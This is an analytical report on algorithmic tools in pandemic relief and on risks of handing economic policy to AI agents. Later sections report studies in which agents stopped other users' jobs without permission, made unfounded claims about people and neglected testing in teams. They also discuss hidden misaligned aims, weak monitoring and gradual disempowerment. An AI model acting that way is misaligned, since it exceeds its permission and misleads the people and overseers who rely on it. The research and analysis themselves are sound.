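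Two further tests suggest that part of the remainder was discrimination. Some smaller banks hired an outside company to automate their processing partway through the programme. Their share of loans to Black-owned firms had been 4.4 percent, and it rose by 6 points compared with similar banks that did not automate. The other test used about 280,000 applications that an online marketplace, Lendio, had sent to banks and fintechs almost at random. At fintechs, Black applicants were as likely as others to get a loan. At conventional lenders they were 12 percent less likely, and when Lendio sent their application to such a lender, they were also 16 percent more likely to end up with no PPP loan from anyone. (One of the researchers works for Ocrolus, a company that processes financial documents for lenders and supplied some of the data.)

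The same lenders also attracted fraud. Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2023), in *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, looked for four warning signs: unregistered businesses, several loans to one home address, implausibly high pay per employee, and job numbers that did not match another relief application. Some borrowers claimed ten employees on the other application but listed only themselves for the PPP. Griffin (2022), in *Testimony by Professor John M. Griffin*, told Congress that 1.41 million loans had at least one of these signs and that they totaled $64.2 billion, about 8 percent of the money lent. The twelve lenders with the most misreporting were all fintechs. The findings also included 938 loans of exactly $20,000 each for crop farming in downtown Chicago.

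Fintech lenders attacked the work's data and methods in a letter to the University of Texas, according to McCombs School of Business' *Uncovering COVID-19 Loan Fraud Schemes*. Financial Advisor's *Fintechs found to be much more likely to OK suspicious PPP loans* reports that one of them, Capital Plus, said it had declined more than 20 percent of the loans that the SBA's website listed as approved or funded. A lender probably declines its more suspicious applications, so counting declined loans could have inflated Capital Plus's figures, but it does not easily explain a pattern across a dozen lenders. An executive of the lender Kabbage gave Morning Consult a different defence, that "if you put too many gates in the way" people in need go without.

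Later official findings mostly supported the researchers. In 2023 the SBA's Inspector General put potentially fraudulent PPP loans at about $64 billion. The SBA disagreed and estimated likely fraud at $36 billion across all its pandemic programmes. In 2024 the Justice Department settled with Kabbage, by then bankrupt, for up to $120 million over allegations that included inflated loans and weak fraud checks. All the large fraud estimates are based on warning signs rather than convictions, so the true amount remains uncertain.

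Automation does not seem to have caused the suspicious lending by itself. Square and Intuit, which also lent online, had some of the lowest rates of suspicious loans, and both already knew many of their customers. Haste does not fully explain the problem either, because the suspicious share of fintech lending was four times as high at the end of the programme, in May 2021, as at the start. Lenders earned fees for approving loans, and the guarantee removed their usual reason to refuse them. In *Is Fraud Contagious?* (2024), Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan also found signs that fraud spread through social connections, with linked areas often using the same fintech lenders.

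Some of the wider access that Howell and colleagues measured may have been fraud, although they tested this and found no evidence that different fraud rates explained their results. Their main sample also ends on 23 February 2021, before the worst months for fraud. Software that handled small loans cheaply could help both honest and dishonest firms, and the programme did not require lenders to tell them apart. Comparing the job numbers on the two relief applications would have been an easy check to automate, since the SBA ran both programmes.

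### Hospital relief paid in proportion to revenue

Congress also gave the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) $178 billion for hospitals and other health care providers, and told it to use the most efficient payment system practicable. HHS began with a formula that needed only one number:

relief = 0.02 × past annual revenue

Suppose two hospitals treat equal numbers of COVID-19 patients. One earned $500 million in the previous year, mostly from well-insured patients, and the other earned $200 million because many of its patients could not pay. The first receives $10 million in relief and the second $4 million, though the second is more likely to run out of cash.

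In a 2020 research letter in the medical journal *JAMA*, Pragya Kakani and colleagues compared COVID-19 relief funding with measures of need in 3,124 counties. The counties with the highest share of Black residents received $506 per resident, compared with $380 in the others, according to the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness's *Allocation of COVID-19 Relief Funding to Disproportionately Black Counties* (2020). But they had more COVID-19 and weaker hospital finances than other counties that received the same funding. Comparing only average payments would therefore have suggested that these counties did well. According to NBER's *Racial Disparities in COVID-19 Hospital Funding*, the researchers' explanation is that Black patients typically receive less treatment for the same diagnosis, so the hospitals that serve them earn less.

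Kakani and colleagues mostly used estimates of what the formula would pay rather than records of actual payments. HHS, which had paid out $62 billion in 40 days, defended its choice by saying other approaches would have taken much longer, according to SouthGATV's *Covid-19 relief fund allocation may shortchange Black communities, new research suggests*.

HHS then added $21 billion for hospitals with many COVID-19 cases and $13 billion for safety-net hospitals, which treat many poor patients (Buxbaum, 2025). A hospital with 161 cases by 10 June 2020 got the extra money, while one with 160 might get none of it unless it met another threshold. *Enhanced COVID-19 Provider Relief, Hospital Finances, and Care for Medicare Inpatients* (Buxbaum, 2025) compares 555 hospitals just above and just below the cut-offs. Among these hospitals, those above the cut-offs received about twice as much relief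 per bed. Their profit margins and cash positions improved, but Buxbaum found no detectable difference in what they spent or in the care they gave to patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people.

Later studies differ on how well the combined payments matched need. *Equity and the uneven distribution of federal COVID-19 relief funds* (2021), which covered 2,709 hospitals, found that those in communities with a very high share of Black residents received meaningfully more. About a fifth of the hospitals received only the revenue-based money, according to Fierce Healthcare's *COVID-19 relief fund distribution fell short*. The HHS inspector general's *Targeted Provider Relief Funds Allocated to Hospitals Had Some Differences* (2023) examined $43 billion of the later payments. It found that rural neighbourhoods where more than 15 percent of residents were Hispanic received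 about 16 percent less per person than those with under 5 percent. Urban and suburban neighbourhoods with many Black residents received about 32 percent more than those with few, and poverty made no meaningful difference.

The inspector general could not examine the original 2 percent payments in this way because HHS had sent that money to parent companies, and no records exist of how much each hospital in a group received. The money therefore cannot be fully traced, even though anyone could work out what the formula should pay.

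### Unemployment benefits and California's fraud screen

Old software influenced the design of the largest pandemic change to US unemployment benefits. State benefits usually replace about half of a worker's wage, up to a cap. Many members of Congress wanted to replace all of it during the shutdowns, which takes a simple calculation for each worker. But states ran their benefits on separate systems, some decades old and written in the programming language COBOL, and officials warned that reprogramming them could take months. Congress settled for adding $600 a week to everyone's benefit, roughly the gap between the average wage and the average benefit.

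If a state paid half of a worker's old wage, up to $450 a week, someone who had earned $500 a week would receive $250 plus the flat $600 federal supplement, for a total of $850, or 170 percent of the lost wage. Someone who had earned $1,500 would receive $450 + $600 = $1,050, or 70 percent. The economists Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra estimated in 2020 that more than two thirds of eligible workers could receive more than they had earned. The flat supplement was quick to pay and hard to miscalculate. It was also generous to low-paid workers, which some legislators welcomed and others opposed.

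In California, unemployment claims rose from about 40,000 a week to an average of 500,000 a week in the first two months of the pandemic, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2022-23 Budget*. Software at the state's Employment Development Department (EDD) checked identities against government records and passed about 40 percent of claims to staff, often because of minor discrepancies. Staff could process 2,000 claims a day, but an average of 24,000 a day arrived from May to July 2020. At that rate, the backlog would reach its actual peak of 1.7 million in 11 weeks. Staff found one fraudulent claim for every 500 they flagged for closer review.

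Meanwhile criminals were claiming from a new federal programme for the self-employed. EDD could not check these claims with an employer, and it automatically backdated them, so a first payment could be several thousand dollars. The California State Auditor found more than 1,700 claims from a single address and over $10 billion in payments that might have been fraudulent. In September EDD stopped the automatic backdating, and fraudulent claims fell dramatically. It then introduced ID.me, a service that compares a photo or video of the claimant with an identity document, and claims continued to fall. This also allowed EDD to process more claims without staff. (ID.me's chief executive later admitted that it had also been searching for claimants' faces in large databases without telling its clients.)

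EDD hired a subsidiary of Thomson Reuters to assign fraud scores to nearly 10 million claims filed before the agency adopted ID.me. In December 2020, it stopped payments on 1.1 million of them without warning and told the claimants to prove their identity. At least 600,000 of the stopped claims were legitimate. KPBS (2022) reported that people went days or weeks without money during a winter wave of the pandemic.

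At most 500,000 of the flagged claims, or 45 percent, were fraudulent, and the true share may be much lower. By mid-February, EDD counted 67,000 as known or suspected fraud, about 6 percent, according to Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud*. Another 454,000 claimants had never opened the email that asked them to verify. Some of them must have been thieves using stolen names, but others may have found work, run out of benefits or missed the message. Yet in a reply that the California State Auditor published, EDD valued 1.6 million other stopped claims at $7 billion in prevented fraud, which assumes that all of them were fraudulent.

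Even at 6 percent, the score's rate of finding fraud was far higher than the 0.2 percent rate of staff reviews, though the two are not quite comparable because the score covered claims made during the wave of fraud. Staff reviews also delayed legitimate claims by at least three weeks, and often by months. California's experience therefore does not show that human review was less harmful than software. The score did more sudden harm, however, because EDD used it to cut off people who were already living on the payments.

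The Legislative Analyst's Office recommended dropping the tool, but EDD kept it for a narrower purpose. EDD's *Fraud Tools Assessment Report* (2023) describes using it to check new claimants for risks such as a suspicious mailing address or imprisonment.

### Vaccines from Washington to the hospital ward

FedScoop's *Unusable and unused vaccine systems hinder Biden's COVID-19 response* describes how Tiberius, a platform that the software company Palantir built for the federal vaccine programme, combined vaccination data and displayed it to officials. The platform had a limited role in allocating doses. The federal government divided the early doses among states by adult population, and states used Tiberius to see their share and choose where to send it. If 3 million doses were available in a week, a state with 2 percent of the country's adults got 60,000, regardless of how many nurses or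 elderly people it had.

The best-known error came from the input data. In December 2020, many states learned that their next vaccine deliveries would be smaller than the forecasts they had planned around. General Gustave Perna, who ran the logistics, apologised and explained that the forecasts had counted doses not yet cleared for release. States noticed the error within days because they could compare the forecasts with the new delivery figures.

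Tiberius's own performance is hard to judge. The government had shipped about 12.4 million doses by 30 December, far below the 300 million it had promised by January, according to Axios' *Federal watchdog finds lack of data, resources impede COVID response* (2021). But no allocation software could have distributed vaccine that had not been made. HHS OIG (2023) found more ordinary obstacles, such as minimum orders that were too large for small clinics and data systems that providers did not understand.

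Stanford's hospital system used a formula to rank staff for its first 5,000 COVID-19 vaccine doses. The list included only seven of its roughly 1,300 residents and fellows, the doctors in training who were treating COVID-19 patients. Some senior staff who worked from home ranked ahead of them. The formula was a set of handwritten rules based on age, job and public health guidance, with no machine learning (Ross and Brodwin, 2020, *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm*). Talking Points Memo's *Only seven of Stanford's first 5,000 vaccines were designated for medical residents* reports that residents heard the formula had put them at a disadvantage because they had no assigned "location".

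A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose staff get one point for each full decade of age and up to three more for the infection rate in their department. A 68-year-old specialist from a department with a high infection rate scores 6 + 3 = 9, even if every appointment is now by video. A 29-year-old resident who moves between wards has no department on file, so gets no points for infection rate and scores 2. Both parts of the rule sound reasonable, and the error appears only when someone applies the rule to the actual staff list. The epidemiologist Andrew Beam told Ross and Brodwin that the developers could have emailed the tool to staff, asked for their details and seen the problem quickly.

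Stanford residents protested on Friday 18 December. In a letter quoted by Michigan Public (2020), they said they understood that leaders had known of the error since Tuesday and had chosen not to fix it. A manager told protesters that the algorithm "clearly didn't work", according to BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020). Stanford apologised, abandoned the formula and gave more doses to residents. It expected to offer the vaccine to all frontline staff within two weeks. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* reports that residents had not known how the hospital ranked people and had no part in the decision.

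### Speed, errors and repair

These tools were all fast by government standards, but the time it took to find and fix their mistakes varied widely.

| Tool | Speed | Main errors | Who found them | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novissi phone model | Survey in September 2020, payments from November | More than half of the poorest missed | Its designers, through the survey | New surveys and a retrained model |
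| PPP lending | $349 billion in 13 days | Black-owned firms underserved by banks, then suspicious loans | Academics and official investigators | New priorities in February 2021, little money recovered by 2022 |
| Hospital formula | $62 billion in 40 days | Too little for hospitals with low revenue and high need | Academics who recalculated it | Extra payments within months |
| California fraud score | Nearly 10 million claims, payments stopped within weeks | At least 600,000 legitimate claims stopped | The claimants who proved their identity | Days or weeks for each person |
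| Stanford formula | A ranking ready for the first doses | Nearly all residents left out | The residents | A new plan within days |

Stanford's error was the easiest to correct because the victims worked in one building, knew each other and could see who was on the list. A farmer whose wealth Togo's phone model overestimated had no similar way to notice the mistake. Researchers could use the survey to estimate how many such people there were, but could identify only those in the sample. Inclusion errors are even harder to find because people who receive money by mistake seldom complain. Griffin testified in 2022 that the SBA was forgiving more than 90 percent of the suspicious PPP loans and that prosecutors had pursued fewer than one in 10,000. Researchers studying the programme could name lenders and trace patterns only because a court had ordered the SBA to release the loan records.

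California's fraud score involved a trade-off between exclusion and fraud, because a higher cut-off would have stopped fewer legitimate claims but let more fraudulent ones through. The more successful repairs avoided this trade-off. Ending automatic backdating made fraud less profitable, and ID.me supplied information that the old checks lacked, so honest claimants also got through faster. The PPP could have made a similar improvement by comparing job numbers across applications.

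### Which lessons apply to more capable AI

Some of these failures happened because the tools were too simple, and better AI might prevent them. The clearest case is California's queue of 1.7 million claims, many of which needed someone to read a document and resolve a small discrepancy. Language-model agents are suited to that kind of work, and a modest error rate might have been better for claimants than months without income. An agent might also have flagged seven residents out of 1,300 as a strange result, or checked who was working from home. But nobody has tested such agents in an emergency on this scale, and criminals can use similar ones to forge convincing payslips.

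The simplicity of the 2020 tools had other advantages. Kakani and colleagues could recalculate hospital payments from old accounts because the formula had one input. Stanford could abandon its rules over a weekend because people understood what they did. A fixed formula also treats identical cases identically, so its errors form patterns that the people affected can recognise. Language-model agents in the simulated supply chains described earlier placed different orders when given the same prompt and demand. If an agent wrongly refused one resident and approved another with the same job, finding the fault would take a statistical study, and residents might never protest.

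Several problems would remain no matter how capable the system was. In Togo, most eligible people dropped out before the model scored anyone, and better predictions would not have helped people without phones. The hospital formula calculated what HHS had asked for, so a more capable system with the same instructions would have made the same payments. PPP fraud grew as people learned how the program worked, and people would also try to learn how an AI system worked.

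Even a more accurate score would wrongly flag many people when used to screen a whole population. If California's score had wrongly flagged half as many legitimate claims, the state would still have stopped payments to about 300,000 people. EDD could have spared most of them by asking for proof of identity before it stopped payments, though this would have meant paying some thieves for a few more weeks.

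## Wrong targets, gamed data and agents with other aims

Like HHS's hospital formula, an AI system that manages part of an economy could follow its instructions exactly and still produce a bad result, because it optimizes whatever its objective function measures. The people it affects can also learn to exploit that measure, and language-model agents do not always follow their instructions.

### The value judgement in a loss function

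Suppose an automated rate-setter tries to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = (inflation − 2)² + λ × (unemployment − 4)²

The weight λ sets how much a miss on unemployment counts compared with an equal miss on inflation. Option A leads to 4 percent inflation and 5 percent unemployment, and option B to 2.5 percent inflation and 8 percent unemployment.

| λ | Loss under A | Loss under B | Choice |
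|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 16.25 | A |
| 0.25 | 4.25 | 4.25 | Tie |
| 0.1 | 4.1 | 1.85 | B |

Economic data can help to estimate how many people would lose their jobs under option B, but they can't show how much extra inflation is worth accepting to prevent those losses. A pensioner with savings might reasonably prefer B, and a construction worker might reasonably prefer A.

Squaring the misses is also a judgement, because it makes one large miss count for more than several small ones. With λ = 0.3, A has a squared loss of 4.3 and B has 5.05, so A ranks first. With plain distances from the targets, A would score 2.3 and B 1.7, so B would rank first. Anything the formula omits does not affect the score, which is why the language model in Mi and colleagues' simulation chose low taxes when its only goal was GDP.

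Committees make the same judgement without writing it down. US law requires the Fed to pursue both stable prices and maximum employment but doesn't specify how to weight them, so members who would choose different values of λ can still vote for the same rate. A trained system needs a specific value. The committee loses some convenient vagueness, but outsiders can see the weight and recalculate the decision with their own.

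### An AI central banker with fixed aims

In VoxEU's *Artificial intelligence as a central banker*, Danielsson and colleagues imagine BoB, the Bank of England Bot, which starts with routine analysis and gradually takes over more of the central bank's work because it is cheap and usually right. But BoB "has no values, only objectives". They compare it to EURISKO, a 1980s program that won a naval war game by sinking its own slowest ships so that the rest of the fleet could move faster. A human admiral would know not to do this without being told. Similarly, a central bank's system told to prevent bank failures might freeze all withdrawals, which would meet its objective but leave people unable to pay their rent.

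The column claims that humans can adjust their objectives and BoB can't. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) gives the best reason to believe this. It says that the aims of the most important decisions in a financial crisis emerge only during the crisis, and that political leaders direct the process. In September 2008, the US authorities let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail and rescued the insurer AIG the next day. Officials gave reasons for treating the two differently, but it is hard to imagine a formula written the year before that would have included those reasons.

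But the claim is too strong when applied to machines. An engineer can change λ in a minute. A system trained by reinforcement learning would then need retraining, and its new policy would have no track record, but a language-model agent needs only new wording. It can also interpret the wording it has, as ChatGPT and Claude did when they cited a clause about caution to justify departing from the rule in Fitzgerald's mandate. BoB lacks the authority to decide that its objective is wrong, and may also lack the judgment to notice.

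Human revisions are not always improvements either. In August 2020 the Fed stopped treating very low unemployment as a problem in itself. In the loss function, unemployment of 3 percent had previously added λ and now added nothing. The Fed also planned to let inflation run moderately above 2 percent after periods below it. Inflation surged the following year, and critics blamed the new strategy for part of the Fed's slow response. The Fed dropped both changes in 2025.

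The column's argument about trust is stronger. As BoB performs well, the central bank keeps fewer staff and fewer plans for working without it, so switching it off in a crisis becomes dangerous in itself. People could still revise BoB's objective in principle, but by then few of them might know how to run the bank in the meantime.

### When a measure becomes a target

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For example, if 95 people have jobs and 5 are looking for one, the unemployment rate is 5 percent. If one of the five gives up looking, the rate falls to 4/99, or about 4 percent, and the unemployment term of the loss function falls from λ almost to zero, even though nobody has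 found work. A system that controlled benefit rules as well as interest rates might find that discouraging people from looking for work is the quickest way to improve its score.

More often, the people being controlled exploit the measure. From 2007, German banks could use their own risk models to calculate how much capital regulators required them to hold. Capital is expensive, so a bank gained whenever its model rated a loan as safe. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2016), Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig found that the default rates banks predicted for regulators were 0.5 to 1 percentage points too low. Loans made under the new approach defaulted more often than loans under the old one, yet required less capital. The banks also charged higher interest on those loans, which suggests that they knew about the risk, so bad luck during the financial crisis doesn't explain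 this well.

A supervisor's AI system could compare the reported risk with the interest rate, at least until banks realised it was doing so. VoxEU's column argues that BoB would generally lose such contests, because BoB has to watch the whole financial system while an opponent needs only one loophole, and because its fixed objectives make it predictable. Random responses would not help much, according to the column, because supervision has to be fair and transparent and firms could work out the probabilities from repeated decisions. That seems too pessimistic, since a tax office can announce that it will audit one return in fifty without revealing which ones.

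Some people may falsify the data instead. Danielsson and Uthemann note that financial firms record the same activity in different ways and that authorities often don't share what they collect, so honest errors are common and can hide deliberate ones. They also warn that well-funded traders might deliberately create market stress, since those who know it is coming can profit. A false figure does more damage when a system acts on it at once, whereas an official who sees an odd unemployment rate can phone the statistics office first. False records in training data can do harm for longer, because they affect every decision until somebody finds them and retrains the model. The usual protection is to compare sources that one person could not easily alter together, such as a survey of employers and the government's tax receipts.

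### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Data can also mislead when nobody is cheating, because a forecast may change the outcome. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) gives the bank run as the classic example, since a bank can fail just because its customers expect it to. Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues described this problem mathematically in *Performative Prediction* (2020).

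Consider a lender that charges more to groups it expects to default. The higher payments push some borrowers into default, so that for one group:

actual default rate = 4 + 0.5 × predicted default rate

If the model predicts that 4 percent of borrowers will default, 6 percent do. The lender retrains the model, which now predicts 6 percent, and 7 percent default. Further rounds give 7.5 and 7.75 percent, and the rate settles at 8 percent. At that point the forecast is exactly right and a backtest would show no error, although fewer people defaulted at the original price. If each additional percentage point of predicted default raised actual defaults by 1.2 points instead of 0.5, the default rate would rise to 8.8, 14.6 and 21.5 percent and keep climbing. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under some technical conditions, retraining settles down if the data respond weakly enough to the model.

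In monetary policy, acting on a good forecast often keeps it from coming true. Suppose a model predicts 5 percent inflation, the central bank raises interest rates, and inflation turns out to be 2.5 percent. The model looks wrong because the bank acted on its forecast. If it is retrained on many such episodes, it might predict low inflation from the same warning signs. One solution is to forecast inflation separately for each possible interest rate, but that requires estimating how interest rates affect inflation, which is hard for economists to do.

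### What agents do with conflicting goals

Even with the right objective and honest data, a system of language-model agents may not pursue the objective as intended. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams in which a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 patients to meet the first goal. Even if it treated only 27, the average cost would be (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500)/100 = $1,445, so the agents had to choose between the goals.

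The teams sacrificed more patients than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the team's share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 5 points or less for two older or smaller models. In a second task, a news recommender that had to trade popularity against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. An operator could not have predicted a team's behavior from the single agent's, or from the same team's behavior on another task.

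Transcripts of the sepsis runs showed why. Agents in teams tested the complete program less often, and when they saw that it missed sick patients, they were more likely to leave the problem to someone else. When Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for testing, discovery of the problem and attempted repairs, the average gap shrank from 24 points to 4. The same explanation worked less well for the news recommender. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole program's safety, allow it to change any part, and have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work.

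This matters for economic policy because the teams had the same written goals as the single agents but reached a different compromise, as if someone had changed λ. A central bank that split data collection, forecasting and rate proposals among several agents could end up with a policy nobody chose. But the study tested only Claude models, and they controlled no economic instruments. The researchers also treated the single agent's compromise as the correct one, and a hospital with a limited budget might disagree.

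Agents that serve different people have further problems. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies cases where each user's request is reasonable but a shared resource cannot satisfy them all. It compares two arrangements, one in which each user has a separate agent and the agents can message each other, and one in which a single coordinator serves everyone. The table shows results for two of the five models. Results for the computing budget and the release queue are percentages of the best possible outcome. The clinic result is the share of urgent patients whom the agents booked in time without leaving another patient unbooked.

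| Shared resource | Coordinator, Opus 5 | Separate agents, Opus 5 | Coordinator, Sonnet 5 | Separate agents, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for a software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Appointments at a full clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the computing task, many agents did nothing at all. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Those runs usually had better total results than runs of the same scenario without interference, so a score that measured only the total would have rewarded the behavior. In a fourth task, where personal assistants arranged group orders and bookings, agents made claims about people that they had no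 basis for in more than half of the Claude runs. (Claude Opus 5 judged which claims were unfounded, including those in its own runs, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgments against human ones.)

Of the two studies, this one is closer to an economy, since allocating a scarce computing budget resembles allocating credit or medical supplies. Its apparent support for central planning is limited because the agents had no prices. In a market, a researcher with an unimportant job would have dropped out as computing time became expensive. The coordinator also received every request directly from users who, unlike banks asking for emergency cash, had no reason to exaggerate.

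Some failures were easy to fix. Stricter booking instructions raised the clinic result for separate Opus 5 agents from 71 to 95 percent, above the coordinator's result. In the assistant task, the agent responsible for the order often placed it before receiving another user's request. When the software blocked checkout until that agent had read its messages, 73 percent of previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46 percent when the researchers just ran them again. But each fix suited one task, and the designers found it only after seeing what went wrong.

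Sharing good information can be harmful if all the agents respond identically. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine identical agents chose between two services, A and B, without seeing each other's choices. When they learned that A had started working again, all nine sometimes chose A and left B idle. If each agent had chosen A with a probability of 0.81, they would have completed an average of 7.29 out of a possible eight jobs, more than they completed when they all made the same choice. Similarly, lenders that all move into the same newly profitable market could leave other borrowers without credit.

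### How far developers can vouch for their models

The agents in these failures were trying to do their jobs. A model can also be misaligned because it has aims its developer did not intend, which it may hide. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

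Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed these arguments for METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that the review has no redactions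 and that they changed none of their conclusions.

The review concerns catastrophes, many of which would start with Anthropic's own use of its models, so it doesn't estimate how often a model would set a bad interest rate. But its reasoning matters for delegation. If a model is safe mainly because it can't do much, that is less reassuring as models improve, or when someone gives an existing model control over something like interest rates. A central bank that bought access to such a model would probably know less about it than Anthropic does.

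### Losing influence without any system failing

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a danger that would remain even if every AI system did what its owner asked. It argues that economies serve people because they depend on people's labor and spending. About 60 percent of US GDP pays for labor, and about 70 percent is consumer spending, so people do most of the producing and buy most of what is produced. Workers can strike and consumers can boycott, but their larger influence is automatic, because firms have to offer what people with wages want to buy.

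If AI systems do most of the work, wages shrink as a share of income, and this influence shrinks with them. Firms that insist on human approval lose to faster competitors that don't. Governments that get most of their revenue from taxing AI companies have less reason to listen to citizens, as in some oil-rich states today. Kulveit and colleagues think these changes would reinforce each other, because companies can use their wealth to influence politics and culture in ways that make further automation easier.

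People might not notice, because they could be getting richer. Suppose output rises from 100 to 400 while the share paid in wages falls from 60 to 20 percent. Total wages would still rise from 60 to 80. An automated central bank with the loss function above would report a perfect score both before and after the change if inflation were 2 percent and unemployment 4 percent. In the worst version of the argument, AI-run businesses eventually outbid people for land and energy, and some people can no longer afford necessities.

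*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that if AI systems earn no wages, the income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, and governments can tax and redistribute it. This could concentrate wealth and power among very few people, which the essay considers a serious risk, but it would not disempower everyone. The leaders of a few governments and AI companies would have strong reasons to keep control, and they would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were losing it. The essay also argues that people could respond to problems as they appeared, and that handing decisions to well-aligned AI might give people better results than deciding for themselves.

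Its point about capital income is arithmetically convincing but leaves open how much control owners would have. A shareholder whose AI system makes every investment receives the profits but may have little idea what the investments fund. Property and taxation also depend on the state continuing to protect people who contribute little to its budget. In a discussion of *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one of the researchers behind the original argument says that even if everyone had a fully aligned AI representative, these representatives might not solve important collective action problems in people's favor. For example, each firm may prefer that all firms keep human oversight and still drop its own.

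Jedlička raises a different objection, that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that slows it down, such as organised opposition. People who lost work or influence would form movements, demand laws and perhaps refuse to use the systems. This makes a smooth decline less likely, but the outcome may still not be peaceful, since Jedlička expects the conflict over AI to be highly disruptive in itself.

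The argument is still a forecast. When Kulveit and colleagues wrote, labor's share of US income had stayed near 60 percent for over a century. They propose tracking other figures too, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the amount of money those systems spend without supervision. Central banks don't publish these figures, and an AI system that targeted inflation and unemployment would have no reason to request them.

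## Caps, overrides and trial runs

An operator who can't be sure that a system has the right objective, or will follow it, can still limit what the system does. The usual limits are a cap on each move, a simple rule to fall back on, a trigger that acts at a set threshold, a person who can overrule the system, and an off switch. Firms and governments have used all of these with simpler software and formulas, and several of the limits have failed.

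### How large a move to allow

The main theoretical argument for small moves comes from Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*. Suppose inflation is x points above target. Each unit of tightening lowers it by b points on average, but the true effect varies around b with a variance of σ². For a tightening of size u:

expected squared miss = (x − b × u)² + σ² × u²

The first term shrinks as the policymaker closes the gap. The second grows with the size of the move, because the effect of a large move is harder to predict. The total is smallest at:

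u = b × x / (b² + σ²)

If b is 1 and σ is 0.5, the best move is x / 1.25, so the policymaker aims to close 80 percent of the gap. With inflation 2 points too high, the expected squared miss is 4 if the policymaker does nothing, 1 after a full move of 2, and 0.8 after a move of 1.6. According to the Banque de France, former Fed chair Jerome Powell compared this caution to starting with a smaller dose of a medicine of uncertain strength.

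Only some kinds of uncertainty justify smaller moves. If policymakers know what a move will do but not which shocks will come next, those shocks add the same amount to the expected miss whatever the move. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Monetary Policy* (2000), from the Reserve Bank of Australia, explains that the best response is then still to close the whole gap. Wide forecast bands therefore justify caution only if they reflect doubt about the policy's effects. According to the same bank's *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Fed, called the principle of making smaller moves under uncertainty extremely wise but admitted that it is not robust.

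Public expectations can reverse the result. Suppose a shock raises inflation by 2 points, and firms then raise prices further by whatever excess they expect the central bank to leave. If the central bank always closes the whole gap, firms add nothing and the expected squared miss is still 1. If it closes only 80 percent, firms expect a fifth of the gap to remain, and the gap grows to 2 / 0.8 = 2.5 points. The central bank still makes a move of 2, but inflation stays half a point too high on average and the expected squared miss is 1.25. Caution is also wrong when a partial response achieves little. For example, a bank that must pay out 30 today, can borrow only 24 and has nothing left to sell still defaults.

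A fixed cap is cruder than Brainard's rule because it reduces only large moves. A quarter-point cap would have stretched the Fed's full-point cut of March 2020 over about four and a half months. The designer also has to know roughly how large a sensible move can be, as the researchers did when they set the Beer Game spending cap from total demand. Fitzgerald's mandate for his chatbots lifts the cap in emergencies, but someone then has to decide what counts as an emergency.

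### A limit that nothing enforced

On 1 August 2012 the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, despite having position limits. The Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to code that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. The code split a large order into small ones and used a counter to determine when to stop. In 2005 Knight moved the counter and did not retest the code. In July 2012 it installed new software that reused the old code's on-switch, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, where the switch still activated the old code.

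When the market opened, that server turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to the system that sent the orders. At that morning's average pace, the positions would have passed $2 million in under a second, and they ended at about $6.65 billion. Staff could see the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but it did not display the limits. Knight's systems had sent 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but staff did not generally read such messages.

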